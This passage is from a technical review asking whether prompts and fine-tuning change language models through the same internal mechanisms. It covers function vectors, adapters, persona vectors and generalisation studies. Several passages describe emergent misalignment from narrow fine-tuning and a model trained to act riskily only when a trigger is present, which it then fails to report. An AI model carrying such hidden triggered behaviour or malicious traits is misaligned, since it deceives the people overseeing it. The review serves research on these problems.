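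Matching a weight change on every query is much harder than matching it on one. The smallest weight change that makes the product for (3, 4) equal (20, 10) leaves the product for the orthogonal input (4, −3) at (−2, −3). If the prefix again receives half the attention, it changes that input to (0.5, 6.5) and the product to (13.5, 6.5). A different key could reduce the prefix's share of attention for this query, but a short prefix can be adjusted in only a few ways to fit many queries at once.

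Converting prompts into weights is easier than the reverse, at least approximately. *Towards Infinite-Long Prefix in Transformer* replaces an extremely long prefix with a few trainable parameters in each layer and proves that the error in attention's output stays small. But as with static patches, the conversion generally isn't exact for all queries in this direction either.

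## Do prompts and fine-tuning use the same internal mechanisms?

A prompt and a weight change can lead a model to the same answer by different internal routes. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that the routes are the same:

- Shared components: the same attention heads, or the same directions in the model's activations, are necessary in both cases. Disabling them removes an ability whether it came from a prompt or from training.
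- Transfer: an intervention that works in the prompted model, such as adding or removing a vector, has the same effect in the fine-tuned model.
- Shared errors: both models fail on the same questions and generalise to the same new ones.

If a prompted model and a fine-tuned model make similar errors, that is only weak evidence that they use the same mechanism, because both start from the same pretrained weights. Different errors are more informative, because models that give different answers can't be doing exactly the same computation, although they may share parts of it.

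Researchers often use activation patching to find the components that matter for a behaviour. They copy an internal vector from a run that produces the behaviour into one that doesn't, as Meng and colleagues did to trace factual recall. If the behaviour appears, the copied vector carries information that can produce it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that several circuits may produce the same behaviour and that the copied vector may not fit the rest of the run that receives it, so researchers should also disable components and patch unrelated ones as a control.

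### One vector for a task

A single vector can carry much of the effect of a prompt's worked examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 attention heads:

1. For a task such as giving a word's opposite, they ran the model on prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token.
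2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They picked the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. The sum of these heads' average outputs for one task is that task's "function vector".

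Adding the function vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its accuracy on queries without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both tests used only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a whole activation vector from a middle layer at the end of a prompt with examples and inserted it into a run on a new query without examples. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while the query alone gave 10–20%. The inserted vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples put verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task requiring the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

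These vectors can produce the behaviour, and there is also evidence that the function-vector heads are necessary for it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

The rank-one identity guarantees a correction for every query at every block, but it doesn't require the corrections for different queries to be similar or to come from a few heads. Using one vector for all queries isn't always enough. In Woo and colleagues' classification tests, a patch that did this performed no better than leaving the examples out of the prompt.

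### Does fine-tuning act through the same vectors?

The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same word pairs that a prompt might contain, then disable the function-vector heads. Research on forgetting comes close. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained four models on one task after another, mostly with LoRA, and measured what happened to their other abilities. Scores usually fell. The researchers then tried two interventions on the fine-tuned models:

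- They took the function vector for HellaSwag from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned one. HellaSwag scores rose by an average of 7.3 points, using the best of five layers.
- They subtracted the function vector of the task the model had just learned. In one case, the HellaSwag score rose from 39.5 to 49.1.

Both results are evidence of transfer. The first shows that a fine-tuned model still responds to a vector that came from prompting the original. The second is more informative about how fine-tuning works, because it suggests that training had pushed the model towards the new task even on unrelated questions, along a direction that prompts with examples of that task also produce.

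The evidence on shared components is less favourable. Jiang and colleagues found that the set of important heads changed during fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 2 7B with a new method that penalises changes to the original heads' outputs, it still learned the new tasks, and its final scores on three task sequences were 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than with plain LoRA training. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a task while largely preserving what these heads produce. However, the method also rewarded the model for matching the output that the function vector would cause, so the experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

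Fine-tuning can also damage a model's use of prompts. After plain LoRA training on a sequence of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell by 10.5 points with no examples in the prompt and by 34.7 points with five. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites other experiments with the same trade-off. This suggests that prompting and fine-tuning rely on some of the same weights, but it doesn't show that they use those weights in the same way.

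There is better evidence for shared components in the narrower case of entity tracking, a model's ability to keep track of what a text says about different things. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes earlier work in which activation patching showed that fine-tuning strengthened the original model's mechanism rather than replacing it. But both models were reading information from the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a model uses the same mechanism for a fact trained into its weights as for one it reads in the prompt.

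### Fine-tuning that adds a nearly constant vector

Some LoRA adapters do something very simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a fine-tuned model uses information that its training data implies but never states. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, then tested whether it could name the city. In other tasks, they trained the model to make consistently risky or safe choices, or to predict the outputs of an unnamed mathematical function.

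The researchers put a rank-64 adapter on one MLP matrix and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter pushed activations along the same line whatever the text was about.

A rank-one change always does this. A rank-64 adapter can use 64 independent directions, but training left nearly all of them unused.

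The cosines don't show that the added vector had a constant length, or even a constant sign. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a single fixed vector in place of the adapter. This vector matched or outperformed the adapter on the tests of risk preferences, cities and functions. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so the intervention still depended on where the name appeared.

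Wang and colleagues tested whether this is the direction the model would use if the real name were in the prompt. They computed the difference between the activations for a real name, such as "London", and those for its code name. Adding this difference in early layers also worked well. But in the functions task, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the corresponding differences, and training runs with different random seeds gave vectors that were quite dissimilar from each other. The fine-tuned model and the original evidently don't need to share a direction to give the same answers. They might still share later computations, because several directions can have the same effect on later layers.

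A fixed vector can also make a model's behaviour depend on its prompt. In another task, the model had to make risky choices only when a trigger was present. A vector added at the last token achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples, but the model failed a further test of whether it could report having such a trigger. The vector seems to work by changing what the last token attends to, because the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original model's attention queries at that token in every layer.

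Prompts often do more than add a fixed vector to a model's activations. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes a search, in three language models and three models that also process images, for the transformation that best converts activations under one prompt into activations under another. The results suggest that linear mixing is an important part of this transformation. In linear mixing, the change along one dimension depends on the values along others, which adding a fixed vector can't achieve. Wang and colleagues used different tasks, so the contrast with their results may come from the tasks rather than from the difference between prompting and training. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that few studies compare steering with fine-tuning directly.

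The rank-one identity covers only weight changes calculated from a context, so it can't be used to predict which changes gradient descent will find when training these adapters. The result doesn't follow from the work on hypernetworks either. Its adapters for different passages share a common component, but that describes how the weights vary between documents and doesn't show whether one adapter adds the same vector at every token.

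### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) connect prompts and training more directly. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice. Researchers find it by prompting the model to show the trait, then to suppress it, and taking the difference between the average activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the process can start from only a written description of the trait.

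According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors also predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. One such change is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The suggested explanation is that the model can fit the training data more easily by moving along an existing "evil" direction than by learning a habit specific to code.

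A vector found with prompts also works on a fine-tuned model, which is good evidence of transfer but weaker evidence that prompts and training produce the trait in the same way. A model that is writing malicious text probably has activations typical of malicious text, whatever the cause, so subtracting the vector could suppress malice from any source.

The directions seem to exist before either intervention. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, still changed the corresponding traits after the rest of its training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in moderately to highly similar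 ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, misalignment from narrow fine-tuning was very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove it at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses.

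Activations can also be very similar even when a prompt and fine-tuning change them in different ways. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B prompted to have a personality with versions fine-tuned to have it, and reports cosine similarities above 0.90 between their activations in every layer. But suppose the original model's activation is (10, 0, 0), the prompt adds (0, 3, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 3). The two changes are orthogonal, yet the resulting activations have a cosine similarity of 0.92 because both are mostly the original activation. Subtracting the original activation first would make the comparison fairer.

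### Changes in different layers

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They gave models up to five examples in the prompt, or fine-tuned them to reach a similar accuracy. They then grouped the activation vectors for about 9,000 questions into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the letters of the answers, where one is a perfect match and zero is the match expected by chance.

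| Model | Match with subjects, early layers, five examples | Match with answers, late layers, five examples | Match with answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | Below 0.05 | About 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | About 0.45 |

With no examples in the prompt, the match with subjects was below 0.27, and the early layers of the fine-tuned models were similar. So prompting had its clearest effect in the first half of the network, and fine-tuning in the second half.

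Part of this pattern has simpler explanations. MMLU supplies only five development examples per subject. If the examples came from the question's own subject, as is usual, all prompts on that subject contained nearly the same text, which would make their activations more similar. In the late layers, the clusters become sharper when a model is more confident, so fine-tuning may have increased confidence without changing how the model finds the answer. The late-layer difference also doesn't hold for every model, and the larger Llama model is an exception.

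Doimo and colleagues measured how activations are arranged but didn't intervene on them. Their results therefore show where the effects of prompting and fine-tuning differ, but not which components are necessary.

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning more directly, using Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They used the same examples for both methods, then compared the outputs of every attention layer as the models answered 100 test questions. The outputs were more alike near the beginning and end of the network than in the middle, and the overall similarity was low. Mishra et al. conclude that the two methods work through different mechanisms.

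Under the rank-one identity, a model with exact token-patches matches the prompted model after every block, although its attention outputs differ. Low similarity between attention outputs therefore doesn't rule out a close match elsewhere in the block. Comparing the vectors after each block would better test whether fine-tuning had produced something like the patches.

Mishra and colleagues also trained adapters to reproduce the prompted model's attention outputs, either as the only training step or before ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3 4B with four training examples.

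| Task | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | Matching activations | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| StrategyQA (true or false) | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 87.7% | 88.3% | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 30.0% | 27.9% | 24.0% | 31.8% |

On SST-2 and StrategyQA, matching the prompted model's activations recovered most of the prompt's advantage over fine-tuning. A low-rank weight change can therefore reproduce more of what a prompt does inside the model than ordinary fine-tuning achieves, but the ordinary fine-tuning objective doesn't include matching activations. Doc-to-LoRA's objective doesn't either, because it compares only output probabilities.

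### Do they make the same mistakes?

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages to test whether prompting and fine-tuning produce the same errors. Each language was a set of strings, such as sequences of digits, that follow the rules of an invented grammar. They gave 18 open models sample strings, either in the prompt or as training data, and measured the probability each model assigned to new strings from the same language.

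The same strings tended to be difficult with both prompting and fine-tuning, with correlations that were positive but below 0.8. Some of this agreement could come from the original model, since certain strings may be difficult for it before any learning. Subtracting its scores would give a better measure of what the two kinds of learning share.

The correlation tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Two perfect learners would agree completely because both would give every string its true probability, so at least one method was not approaching those probabilities. Fine-tuning eventually distinguished real strings from ones with a single error almost perfectly. Prompting was usually worse and varied a lot between models, so the falling correlation may reflect how much each method had learned as well as how it learned.

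Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on altered versions of the grammar, and both succeeded only when the change was small. Tests with facts show a much larger difference. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning.

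One dataset had 3,600 statements about invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". The test was to match the description to one of four names. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce at the end of a statement, regardless of the description.

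A likely reason is that training on a statement makes the description more probable after the name, but does little to make the name more probable after the description. When the statement is in the prompt, attention can find the description and retrieve the name next to it.

Another dataset had 69 syllogisms with made-up words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." For this example, the model had to pick from six possibilities the conclusion that related "troff" to "yomp". Fine-tuning brought the model's accuracy somewhat above chance, and prompting did much better.

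The gap was smaller with more complex material. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 2,200 short articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories, using invented words for real animals, objects and properties. Fine-tuning alone now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other statements in the articles supported them. Prompting was still better on reversals and syllogisms, but it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the articles. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some of these tests, including syllogisms.

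These differences in generalisation mean the two methods can't be doing the same computation throughout, but they don't show that weights are unable to store facts in a flexible form. Lampinen and colleagues also used a model to generate reversals and other inferences from the training data, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases better on the articles.

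For each reversed question, the rank-one identity supplies a token-patch that gives the prompted model's answer. It doesn't show whether training on the original statements would lead to such a patch. If a prompt acted like ordinary gradient descent on its text, the prompted model should also have had trouble with reversals, but it didn't.

Results from hypernetworks don't settle the question. Doc-to-LoRA is trained on questions and answers about a document, so it could learn to store a fact in a way that lets the model recall it in both directions, but its six question-answering benchmarks don't test reversals separately. Generating adapters from the celebrity statements would show whether the adapted model's errors are more like those of a prompted model or a fine-tuned one.
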